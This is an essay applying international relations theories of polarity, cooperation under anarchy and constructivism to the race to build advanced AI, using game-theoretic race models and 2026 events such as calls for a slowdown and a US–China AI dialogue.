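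Waltz expected the opposite, because he thought that a power with no equal would take on too much abroad and that other states would fear what it might do later even if it behaved well now. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro later questioned whether unipolarity was peaceful. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), he counted the United States as being at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. These wars were against much weaker states, so they don't refute Wohlforth's claim about rivalry between great powers.

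Wohlforth's claim that unipolarity would last has held up less well. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, an article on systems with three great powers, counts China, Russia and the United States as today's three poles. Someone who gives more weight to the size of economies than to nuclear arsenals would leave out Russia and count two. Waltz's theory can't settle which count is right without a rule for weighing one kind of capability against another.

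### What the statistical tests found

Wayman argued in *Bipolarity and War* that the two sides in the debate were partly discussing different things. Waltz focused mainly on how power is distributed, whereas Deutsch and Singer were more interested in how states line up as friends and enemies. In the early 1970s, for instance, power was still bipolar because the United States and the Soviet Union were far stronger than any other state, but friendships and hostilities had become less bipolar as the two blocs loosened.

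Wayman studied the major powers from 1815 to 1965 and classed power as bipolar whenever the two strongest held more than half of the major powers' capabilities. By this measure, power was multipolar 34 per cent of the time. Only 27 per cent of the major powers' wars against other states began in multipolar years, so wars were, if anything, slightly rarer then. But three quarters of the wars that began in multipolar years were large, while three quarters of those that began in bipolar years were small.

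This supports Waltz less than it seems to. On this measure, power was bipolar for about two thirds of the 150 years, most of them long before the Cold War, so many of the "bipolar" years had several great powers by Waltz's count. The multipolar years also include both world wars, and a few events of that size can decide the result.

The evidence on alliances is also mixed. Wayman found less war in the twentieth century after alliance blocs had loosened, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but he found signs of the reverse in the nineteenth century. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, another political scientist, had grouped states into clusters and found more war in the twentieth century when there were more possible pairs of clusters. He included all states, even minor ones. In 1960 one of his clusters consisted of Finland and Mongolia, and adding it to ten others raised the number of pairs from 45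 to 55, the same increase that adding NATO would have produced.

Later research has not resolved this difficulty. *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited* tested five measures of polarity on wars from 1816 to 1992 and found initial evidence that wars last longer when there are more poles. *A comparative test of theories of polarity and conflict* (2009) describes earlier results as inconsistent and attributes this partly to the lack of a comparable definition of polarity. The tests provide some evidence that wars are larger and longer when power is more evenly spread, but little evidence that they are more frequent.

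### A model of a race between AI teams

Writers on AI have asked a similar question about the number of developers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

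A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader takes every precaution, the follower can win by choosing a safety level just below 0.8. Winning that way is worth almost 0.8 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.5, so the follower will lower its safety to win. The leader therefore has to reduce its own safety to 0.4, the point at which the follower no longer gains by overtaking it. The follower would then have to go down to 0.2 to win, and that victory would be worth 0.2, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 times 0.5). So the leader wins, with a 60 per cent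 chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5 or more, it could have won with complete safety.

In this case, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*. If each team knows only its own capability, *c*, it chooses a safety level of *c*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), where *n* is the number of teams. If teams don't know their own capability either, each chooses *μ*/(*ne*). Safety is capped at 1 in all three cases. The table gives the chance of disaster when *e* is 1 and *μ* is 4. At that value of *μ*, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

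| Capabilities the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% |

More teams make disaster more likely here, largely because they narrow the leader's advantage. The average gap between the best team and the second-best is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so it falls from 1.33 with two teams to 0.67 with five. Information makes disaster more likely because a leader who knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to take less care.

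Adding teams can make disaster less likely in the model. If *μ* is 1, *e* is only 0.05 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from about 37 to 31 per cent. The best of five teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, and since no team much minds losing, it can use its extra ability to be careful. Enmity can also matter as much as the number of teams. With five teams that know everyone's capabilities and a *μ* of 4, halving *e* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 45 to 27 per cent, which is nearly as good as removing three of the teams.

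The model leaves out a great deal. Teams choose once, can't make agreements, and know that the best score will win. There is only one winner and one kind of disaster. The percentages illustrate how the assumptions work together and are not forecasts.

### Later models

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax the assumption that the highest score always wins. They call a race decisive if a small advantage greatly improves the chance of victory. Rivals then compete less if they learn that they are far apart, and harder if they learn that they are close. In their model, making everyone's capabilities public is safer than leaving each state to know only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. This matters for policy because the 2016 model by itself could discourage governments from letting rivals see their progress.

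Stafford, Trager and Dafoe combined features of nuclear arms races with those of patent races, in which success is uncertain and coming first brings an advantage. According to Hatz's summary, they found that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and that investing in safety can increase total risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. For example, a new safety technique might halve the danger of any system. If a developer responds by releasing a system that would otherwise be three times as dangerous as the one it had planned, the danger still rises by half.

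These models suggest that the number of rivals matters less than how close they are, how much they mind losing, and how much a small lead is worth. They also make the argument about attention less useful for AI. A naval power builds ships against particular enemies, but a developer that wants to be first has to beat its strongest rival, however many rivals it has, so a distant fifth competitor does not distract it from a close second.

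### Counting the contenders in 2026

Among states, the race to build the most capable AI systems has two main contenders, the United States and China. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimated around the end of 2025 that every model to lead its capabilities index since 2023 had been American. Chinese models had matched them about seven months later on average, though the gap ranged from four to fourteen months. Several other countries have AI developers, but none has kept up with the leaders.

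The field is larger if we count companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been the strongest American developers, and Meta and xAI compete with them. Three companies make three pairs and five make ten, not counting Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no other company clearly matched it for most of a year, but the lead can also change quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic moved ahead of OpenAI in the rankings within a few weeks.

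By the standard of the race models, this position is worrying because several capable developers are close together and know it from published test results. But the rankings cover only released models. Developers can't measure the models their competitors have kept back, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, so each knows its own capabilities but only some of its competitors'.

Anyone can download the open-weight models that some developers publish, which adds many more actors to the count. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall, on average. That estimate is now about a year old, and when progress is fast, even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. Still, if the lag remains nearly that short, limiting the number of leading developers would only temporarily control who has a given capability.

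### Why developers are not great powers

Companies can merge or break up much more easily than states can. In 2023 Google combined its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and in 2021 former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Each event changed the number of serious developers without a war or a revolution. A government can also merge the companies in its jurisdiction or limit what they build, so the number of developers is partly a choice, whereas Waltz treated the number of great powers as something governments mostly have to accept.

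Developers also have stakes in one another that great powers rarely have. Google competes with Anthropic but has invested billions of dollars in it, so it gains something even when Anthropic wins a customer from it. In the race model, this would lower Google's enmity. Deutsch and Singer thought overlapping loyalties of this kind would moderate conflict, though Wayman warned that rivals can exploit them, for example by stirring up one dispute to split a coalition that opposes them on another. American and Chinese developers have far fewer such ties to each other.

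Leading in AI also does not guarantee power. Hatz notes that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, useful across the economy, and not a specific weapon. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that such technologies strengthen the country that spreads them most widely through its economy, which may not be the country that invents them. Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power largely by using new machine tools across many industries. If AI follows the same pattern, a few months' lead among developers may matter less than how well firms, hospitals and armies learn to use AI systems.

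Ding's argument concerns economic power that builds up over decades, so it is weaker against someone who expects a sudden leap to superintelligence. Diffusion can also be dangerous. If each group with a certain capability had an independent 0.1 per cent chance a year of using it to cause a catastrophe, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be about 2 per cent with 20 such groups and about 86 per cent with 2,000. This risk depends on how many groups have the capability, so it hardly matters whether three companies or five built it first.

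### One project, two or many

A single project would have no rival, so its managers could delay a release without losing a race. It would need to secure only one set of computers, and could bring the best safety researchers together. But nobody outside it could easily check its claims or correct its mistakes, and the people in charge would hold the dangerous power over their fellow citizens that Katzke and Futerman describe. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2024, tentatively concludes that merging Western efforts would be a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate power.

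A single global project would also need rivals to accept it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to the work that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could suspect the same of an international AI project that started from the American lead. Secrecy would not keep rivals far behind for long either. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied the Manhattan Project, concluded that key ideas would leak even under wartime security and other teams would stay close behind.

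If there were two projects, one American and one Chinese, each government would have one main rival to watch and bargain with. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, so two AI rivals might also cooperate to limit the spread of dangerous systems. But in race models, two closely matched projects are the most dangerous case, especially if each government thinks the other's victory would be a disaster. Under Cold War bipolarity, a superpower that fell somewhat behind in missiles could also still retaliate with those it had, a safeguard that an AI race may lack.

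With many projects, no group controls the technology alone, and outsiders can compare what different developers claim. If one developer makes a serious error that affects only its own system, customers can switch to another. But with many projects, there are also more places where someone can steal a system, more developers who might ignore a danger, and usually a smaller lead for the most careful developer. Having alternatives doesn't help if a single failure is bad enough to harm everyone.

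The choice also depends on which race a merger would end. If the American government merged its leading developers, they would no longer have to race each other, but they would still have a Chinese competitor. If pooling their chips and staff increased the American lead from 0.2 to 0.6 in the race model, with both sides' enmity at 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 80 to 40 per cent. In the model, the weaker side cannot respond by spending more, stealing the work or attacking the data centres, but a merger under government control might give China reason to do all three.

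## Cooperation without a government: institutions, repeated play and international society

If China and the United States agreed to slow their AI projects, no court could make either of them keep its word. Realists usually expect little from such agreements for this reason. Jervis started from the same premise, but he asked "why are we not all dead?" because he thought the dangers of anarchy left our survival unexplained.

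Part of his answer is that the temptation to cheat depends on payoffs, which vary and which people can change. Two states are more likely to cooperate if they would gain more from joint restraint or less from cheating, or if they would lose more from an open contest or less from being cheated. Jervis illustrates the last of these with the final years of white rule in Rhodesia. He supposes that white residents would stay if most of the others stayed, but that anyone who left late in a mass exodus would get little for a house or farm. Each therefore had a reason to leave early. A guarantee of fair payment to everyone who left would have made people more willing to stay, because they would not have needed to leave before their neighbours. Similarly, a country that could restart a halted AI project within weeks would lose less if its rival cheated, so it could halt first at less risk.

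Other scholars turned this into a research programme. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) asks how cooperation is affected by payoffs, the number of players and the "shadow of the future" (how much the players care about later rounds), and how governments might alter each of them. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane use the same three factors but add that perceptions are always significant and often decisive. A government that misreads its rival's payoffs may race even when both would prefer restraint.

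### A worked example

Two states each choose between racing and restraint. The numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning. In the last column, any racing brings a 20 per cent chance of a disaster worth −10 to both states, whatever else they would have gained.

| A state's choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff if racing is safe | Payoff if racing is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Restraint | 3 | 3 |
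| Race | Restraint | 5 | 2 |
| Race | Race | 1 | −1.2 |
| Restraint | Race | 0 | −2 |

If racing is safe and the states choose only once, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A state that races gets 5 instead of 3 if its rival shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both showed restraint.

Suppose the two states choose again every year, and each restrains itself until the other races, then races for ever. A state that cheats now loses the benefits of cooperation in later years. Let *w* be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Keeping the bargain brings 3 a year, which is worth 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 a year afterwards, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping the bargain is at least as good whenever *w* is 0.5 or more.

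Milder threats can also sustain cooperation. Axelrod invited scholars to submit computer programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the winner, tit for tat, cooperated first and then copied the other player's last move. He also pointed to the Western Front in the First World War, where British and German infantry who faced each other for weeks often avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same, even though their commanders had forbidden such restraint.

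Cooperation may be harder in an AI race than in the trenches, because the soldiers could expect to face the same men tomorrow, while an AI race may end when somebody wins. If a state would otherwise weight next year at 0.9, and there is a 30 per cent chance each year that the race ends for good, the effective weight is 0.63 and the bargain still holds. At 50 per cent, the weight falls to 0.45 and each state does better by cheating. Such an agreement is therefore easiest to keep when powerful AI seems far away, but governments also see the least need for one then.

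The risk of disaster can turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt even if the states play only once. Let *p* be the chance that racing causes the disaster. Racing alone then has a payoff of 5 − 15*p*, which is less than 3 once *p* is above 2/15, or about 13 per cent. Above that point, a state that was sure of its rival's restraint would also choose restraint. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion about superintelligence, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, also disputes the popular comparison.

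States in a stag hunt still need to trust each other. If the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, a state that holds back instead of racing gains 1 if its rival also holds back (3 instead of 2) and loses 0.8 if the rival races (−2 instead of −1.2). Holding back is the better choice if the probability that the rival will hold back is at least 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44.

This result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If each racing state brought its own independent 20 per cent chance of disaster, two racers would bring a 36 per cent chance, and the payoff from mutual racing would be −2.96. That is worse than the −2 for holding back alone, so each state would do better to hold back whatever its rival did. A government's choice therefore depends heavily on whether it thinks its own project adds to the danger or believes the other side's project has already created all of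 it.

### What institutions can do

Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) examines why governments that can't be forced to keep agreements still set up organisations to oversee them. He argued that institutions, even without police or an army, make agreements easier to reach and give governments better information about one another. They also make it more damaging for a government to break a promise, because it will have to deal with the same partners again on other matters.

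One of his cases is the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded after the oil crisis of 1973. In 1979, when the Iranian revolution cut supplies, its members bid against each other for oil and the price more than doubled. When war between Iraq and Iran cut supplies again the next year, the agency urged members to draw on their stocks instead, and there was less panic buying. Stocks were also higher by then, so the agency was only part of the reason. Keohane's theory could apply to rivals, but the agency's members were friendly market economies, so this case is much weaker evidence about the United States and China than Soviet–American arms control is.

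### The objection from relative gains

In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco objected that this approach overlooks what states fear under anarchy. A government may turn down a profitable deal because its partner would gain more and might later use the difference against it. Grieco expressed this in a formula that multiplies the rival's lead by *k*, a number for how much the state minds being behind, and subtracts the result from the state's own payoff. If the state is ahead, the formula adds to its payoff.

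Mutual restraint in the table gives both sides 3, so there is no gap between them. But racing alone becomes more attractive and being left behind becomes worse. When racing is safe and *k* is 1, the weight on the future must be at least 0.78 to sustain restraint, up from 0.5. When racing carries a 20 per cent chance of disaster, racing alone opens an average gap of 4, so it is worth 2 + 4*k*. This exceeds 3 when *k* is above a quarter, so even a moderate dislike of falling behind can turn the stag hunt back into a Prisoner's Dilemma, despite the considerable shared danger.

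Robert Powell replied in 1991 that states don't value relative gains for their own sake, but worry about a rival's gains if the rival could use those gains to attack. The worry should therefore fade when war is too destructive to be a real option. If Fearon is right that a lead in AI would not cancel nuclear deterrence, Powell's argument applies to the survival of the United States and China, but not to their rivalry over Taiwan or trade.

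Duncan Snidal answered in the same year that relative gains matter much less when there are many states, because a state that refuses a good bargain with one partner falls behind the states that accept such bargains. His argument is hard to apply to the race for the most capable AI, which has two main contenders, because he accepted that concern about relative gains is strongest between two states.

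### Two models of restraint

Two mathematicians at RAND, an American research organisation, devised the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1950. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when the game describes a race to AGI. They model two identical countries that each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country will build AGI. The winner gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, *c*. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability *x*, which is below one half.

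Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is less, they are in a coordination game like the stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25. Accelerating alone then adds 2 to the expected prize, so the countries can settle on restraint only if they believe the shared cost is more than 2.

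Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose in each of many rounds, any of which may produce AGI and end the game. Until then, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress. If mutual restraint brings better returns than mutual acceleration, and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, the threat of permanent acceleration can hold both countries back. To continue the example, let *c* be 1, so that a single round would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Let a round without AGI pay each country 1 if both restrain themselves, 0.5 if both accelerate, and 1.5 to a country that accelerates alone. By the model's formula, restraint lasts only if AGI has a less than 50% chance of arriving in each round. It is unclear whether restraint does bring better interim returns, because two countries that both hold back would save money but have weaker products to sell.

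In every version of this model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too. This is because the model assumes that both countries suffer the shared harm whenever one of them accelerates, even if the careful one builds AGI first, so a careful country can't reduce the danger by winning. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate on the way to AGI, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

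Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume instead that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully the winner worked. In their model, a state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, while a state that chooses a moratorium and still wins causes none. They base the 15 per cent on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a one in ten chance of disasters on this scale. The other variables are how far ahead the leading state is, how much winning matters, how uncertain the result is, and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of a safe victory.

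For two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty, the paper's formulas give two thresholds. If both governments think a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good, they race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each chooses a moratorium if it trusts the other to do the same. Above 8.9, each chooses a moratorium even if the other races. With twice as much uncertainty, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. The paper presents this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the states always wins in the model, so the variable measures how much luck decides the winner. When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners.

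Roussel and colleagues also find that the two states behave differently when the leader is far enough ahead. The leader can then choose safety and still expect to win, while the laggard races because it has no other hope of winning. If the lead is twice the advantage the laggard gains by racing, and there is little uncertainty, the careful leader would still win about 82 per cent of the time.

A state that observes the "moratorium" in this model keeps working, but more slowly and safely. Between equal states with little uncertainty, one that pauses alone still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, which cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 12. This is the only reason it might pause while its rival races. If it stopped completely and had no chance of winning, it would give up the prize and the risk would stay at 15 per cent. The finding that self-interest can lead a state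 to hold back alone is therefore much better support for careful development than for a ban. The finding that two states may both prefer a moratorium if they trust each other does not depend on a pausing state still being able to win, and the RAND model also supports it.

The paper also argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, so the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Its evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024, including open letters, opinion polls, the founding of AI safety institutes and President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. None of this affects the mathematics, but the claim that governments are growing more fearful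 needs more recent evidence about decision-makers.

### Bull and the society of states

These models treat states as calculating actors with no social ties. Scholars of the English School, a tradition that developed in Britain after the Second World War, think this leaves out much of how states behave. Hedley Bull gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He argued that states form a system once they have enough contact to take one another into account. They form a society when they also recognise some common interests, regard themselves as bound by common rules, and share in running common institutions.

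Bull used "institutions" to mean long-standing practices more than organisations with offices. He named the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, war, and the management of world affairs by the great powers. War belongs on the list because states have rules about who may fight and why. He thought every society needs some protection against violence, some assurance that people will keep their promises, and some stability of possession. States can have some degree of all three without a world government. For instance, the United States and the Soviet Union protected each other's embassies throughout the Cold War, even while threatening each other with destruction.

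Keohane could explain the embassy example by self-interest, since each government wanted its own diplomats to be safe. Bull would agree that this was part of the reason, but he thought officials also regarded the rule as binding. The two explanations predict different behaviour only when a state would gain from breaking a rule and nobody could retaliate, and such cases are rare and hard to interpret. The English School is therefore better at describing the rules that states have than at predicting which new ones they will accept.

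Members of the English School disagree about how much international rules can cover. Pluralists think states with different values can agree on little more than how to coexist, so they defend sovereignty and non-intervention. Solidarists think states can also agree on wider purposes, such as human rights, and enforce them together. Bull leaned towards pluralism for most of his career because he feared that states would use high principles as a cover for their own aims. The dispute became practical in 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the approval of the UN Security Council. Solidarists such as Nicholas Wheeler saw a case for rescuing people from their own government, while pluralists such as Robert Jackson worried more about the damage to rules that restrain the powerful.

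For AI, a pluralist would look for modest rules that rivals can accept without trusting each other's intentions. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A solidarist could argue that an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten all of humanity, and that states should therefore stop any government or company from building one. Pluralists would ask who decides what is too dangerous, and whether the strongest states would apply the rule to themselves. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan largely because of such doubts.

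### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak (2026), reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right".

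This is roughly what Keohane would have expected. One company took a step that another offered to copy, which would give each of them information about the other without requiring either to slow down first. But Altman's promise was easy to make, and it will become good evidence of reciprocity only when evaluators are working in both companies and can report what they find. Musk's post committed xAI to nothing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its own models. If he means to keep going while others slow down, they have less reason to slow down.

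The American government could turn the companies' promises into law, but it showed little interest. Axios (2026) reports in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* that Trump rejected other guardrails. Rendall and colleagues quote him insisting that the United States is leading China "and will continue to do so." Trump is speaking in terms of relative gains, which suggests a high value of *k*.

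Even so, his government reached an understanding with China less than two weeks later. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". On the same day, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*.

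Pluralists can explain this combination more easily than solidarists can. The two governments disagree about the name of their dialogue, and neither has accepted a limit on what it may build, but each has an interest in knowing whether a strange event in its networks is an attack or an accident. The teletype link of 1963 met a similar need. Institutionalists can also explain the combination, because regular meetings lengthen the shadow of the future. The events therefore don't decide between pluralists and institutionalists. They count against the view that rivals under anarchy can't agree on anything, but they are only weak evidence that either government will slow down.

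More ambitious plans can gain support quickly and lose it again. Hatz describes how leaders seriously considered international control of atomic energy between 1944 and 1951, when the bomb was new and the sense of crisis was strong. Their interest faded as the Cold War set in, partly because of secrecy and quarrels over sovereignty. Governments may likewise be willing to consider limits on AI for only a few years.

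### What each agreement would need to verify

The incident channel needs little verification, since neither side has to prove that it has given anything up. It does need an agreed definition of an incident, and officials who know the facts and will answer. A government that lied through the channel could gain once, but the other side would not believe it in later emergencies.

States can sometimes share safety methods without verifying that their rivals use them. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It didn't have to check whether the Soviets used the information, because it was safer if they did and no worse off if they didn't. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a similar reason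 to share solutions to alignment. But Hatz reports Jeffrey Ding's finding that sharing more complex nuclear safety technologies required close technical cooperation and much more trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. A method for controlling an AI system may likewise be hard to explain without revealing how the system works.

An agreement among companies to slow down would require evaluators to see unreleased models and the largest training runs, since a company could obey a rule about releases while still building stronger systems for its own use. The evaluators would also need protection from the companies they inspect, and the companies would need assurance that coordinating their pace did not break competition law, both of which American authorities could provide.

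No one provides this for governments, so a bargain between the United States and China would depend on how quickly each could detect cheating. When racing is safe, a cheating state in the table earns 5 a year until its rival notices. If that takes *m* years, the bargain holds only if *w*, the weight on the future, raised to the power *m* is at least 0.5. The required weight is 0.71 if cheating goes unnoticed for two years and 0.84 if it takes four years to detect. Abraham and colleagues list the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 among the cases in which a shared danger led adversaries to restrain themselves, but the convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing.

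Inspectors would probably start with data centres and chips, but Rendall and colleagues expect widely available hardware to be enough for superintelligence in the long run. So an agreement based on counting chips would need tighter limits every few years, or another method to replace it.

The more dangerous the two governments think racing is, the less proof the inspectors must supply. In the table, if both put the chance of disaster at 15 per cent, each must be at least 77 per cent confident of the other's restraint before it holds back. If both put the chance at 30 per cent, each needs to be only 22 per cent confident. Evidence that convinces both governments that racing is more dangerous could therefore make up for some of the inspections they refuse to allow.

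## Constructivism: whether beliefs make the structure

In the worked game with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, a state did better by holding back only if it thought its rival was at least 44 per cent likely to hold back too. The game doesn't explain why one government would think its rival 30 per cent likely to hold back and another would think it 80 per cent likely. Constructivists, members of a school of international relations that grew quickly after the Cold War, try to explain such differences. They argue that what states want and whom they fear depend largely on shared ideas, and that these ideas come from how states have treated one another.

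Wendt (1992) gave the best-known version of this argument in *Anarchy is what states make of it*. He accepted Waltz's description of the world as a competitive, self-help system, but denied that anarchy made it that way.

### Wendt's premises

Wendt starts from the premise that people act towards things, including other people, according to what those things mean to them. American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, although both are much weaker neighbours of the United States. In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), he adds that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. Someone who knew only how many weapons each country had would expect the British ones to be the greater threat.

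His next premise is that such meanings come from interaction. Americans have a long history of dealings with Britain, including two world wars on the same side, so they don't fear British weapons. What a state wants also depends partly on the role it has learned. Wendt compares this to a professor's interest in doing research, which makes sense only because universities expect it of professors. He thought the United States and the former Soviet Union seemed unsure of their interests after the Cold War because each had defined itself by its hostility to the other.

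Wendt uses "institution" more broadly than Keohane does, to mean any fairly stable set of identities and interests. He describes three that could exist under anarchy. States may see another's gain as their own loss, they may pursue their own security without regard to what others gain, or they may treat the security of each as the responsibility of all. No authority stands above states in any of these cases, so anarchy alone can't determine which one they are in. Self-help, which covers the first two, is therefore an institution that states have created through their own conduct. Wendt concludes that Waltz's definition of structure must also include the identities and interests of the states in the system.

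He also finds a slip in *Man, the State, and War*. Waltz moves from the claim that war is always possible under anarchy to the claim that it "may at any moment occur". As a permissive cause, anarchy supports only the first claim, because the second also needs an efficient cause.

### Two strangers meet

To show how self-help could arise, Wendt imagines two actors, ego and alter, who meet for the first time. Each has some material strength and wants to survive, but neither wants conquest or glory. Ego makes a gesture, such as advancing, retreating or laying down its arms. Alter can't see ego's reasons, so it guesses at them from the gesture and from what it would mean by the same gesture. It responds, ego interprets the response, and after enough exchanges each has firm expectations about the other. Repeated threats will lead them into a security dilemma, which repeated reassurance may prevent.

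Wendt asks what people would do if aliens arrived. If a thousand spaceships appeared and destroyed New York, people would fight back. If one ship came with what seemed to be a message of peace, they would be very alert but would probably try to reassure the visitors, if only to avoid making a dangerous enemy.

The story shows that anarchy and the wish to survive are not enough to produce hostility. It shows less about real states, because Wendt removed most of the usual sources of hostility before the actors met. E-International Relations' *An Ontological Review of Wendt's 'Anarchy Is What States Make of It'* objects that Wendt claims to begin before any social structure exists but takes the actors for granted. Wendt says that he sets human nature and domestic politics aside to isolate the effects of anarchy. He also grants that the more aggressive those two factors make states, the harder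 it will be for states to see their security as shared.

A single aggressive state can change the whole system, since it will defeat a hundred pacifist ones. But Wendt argues that its effect depends on how the other states already regard one another when it appears. If they distrust one another, they will struggle to combine against it and may quarrel again once it has gone. They may defeat it together and stay on good terms if they already regard an attack on one as an attack on all.

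When Wendt wrote, NATO's future was uncertain. He thought its members need not start to fear each other again after the Soviet threat disappeared, provided they had other reasons to care about each other's security. Mearsheimer had predicted in 1990 that Europe would become more dangerous if the superpowers left. As Wendt would expect, France and Germany have not prepared for war against each other since then. But American troops have stayed in Europe, so Mearsheimer's prediction has not been properly tested.

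### Enemies, rivals and friends

In 1999 Wendt sorted anarchies by the role that states mostly give one another and named the resulting "cultures" after three philosophers. The table's last column applies his roles to AI.

| Culture and role | What each state assumes about the other | What it would fear if the other led in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbesian: enemy | It does not accept our right to exist, and only weakness will limit its violence | Conquest or destruction |
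| Lockean: rival | It accepts our right to exist, but may use force over territory or policy | Defeat in particular disputes, such as those over Taiwan |
| Kantian: friend | It will not use force against us, and will help us if others do | Dependence on its companies |

For Wendt, a role is a position that outlasts the people who fill it, like the American presidency. A new leader in Washington or Beijing therefore inherits a relationship in which both states already have roles.

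Enmity has much the same effects whether or not the enemy is real. A state that thinks it faces an enemy plans for the worst case, assumes the other will attack as soon as it can win, and prepares to strike first if war seems close. The other state sees these preparations and concludes that it was right to be afraid. Wendt therefore calls power politics a self-fulfilling prophecy. He adds that conflict no more supports realism than cooperation undermines it, because shared ideas can produce either.

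Wendt's evidence for a culture of rivalry is that many weak states survive beside strong ones. Australia could occupy Vanuatu and the United States could conquer the Bahamas, probably with little difficulty, but neither does. Wendt attributes this to respect for sovereignty. A realist could answer that the conquests would bring little benefit. States can also move back towards enmity, as Russia did when it invaded Ukraine, whose borders it had recognised in a 1997 treaty.

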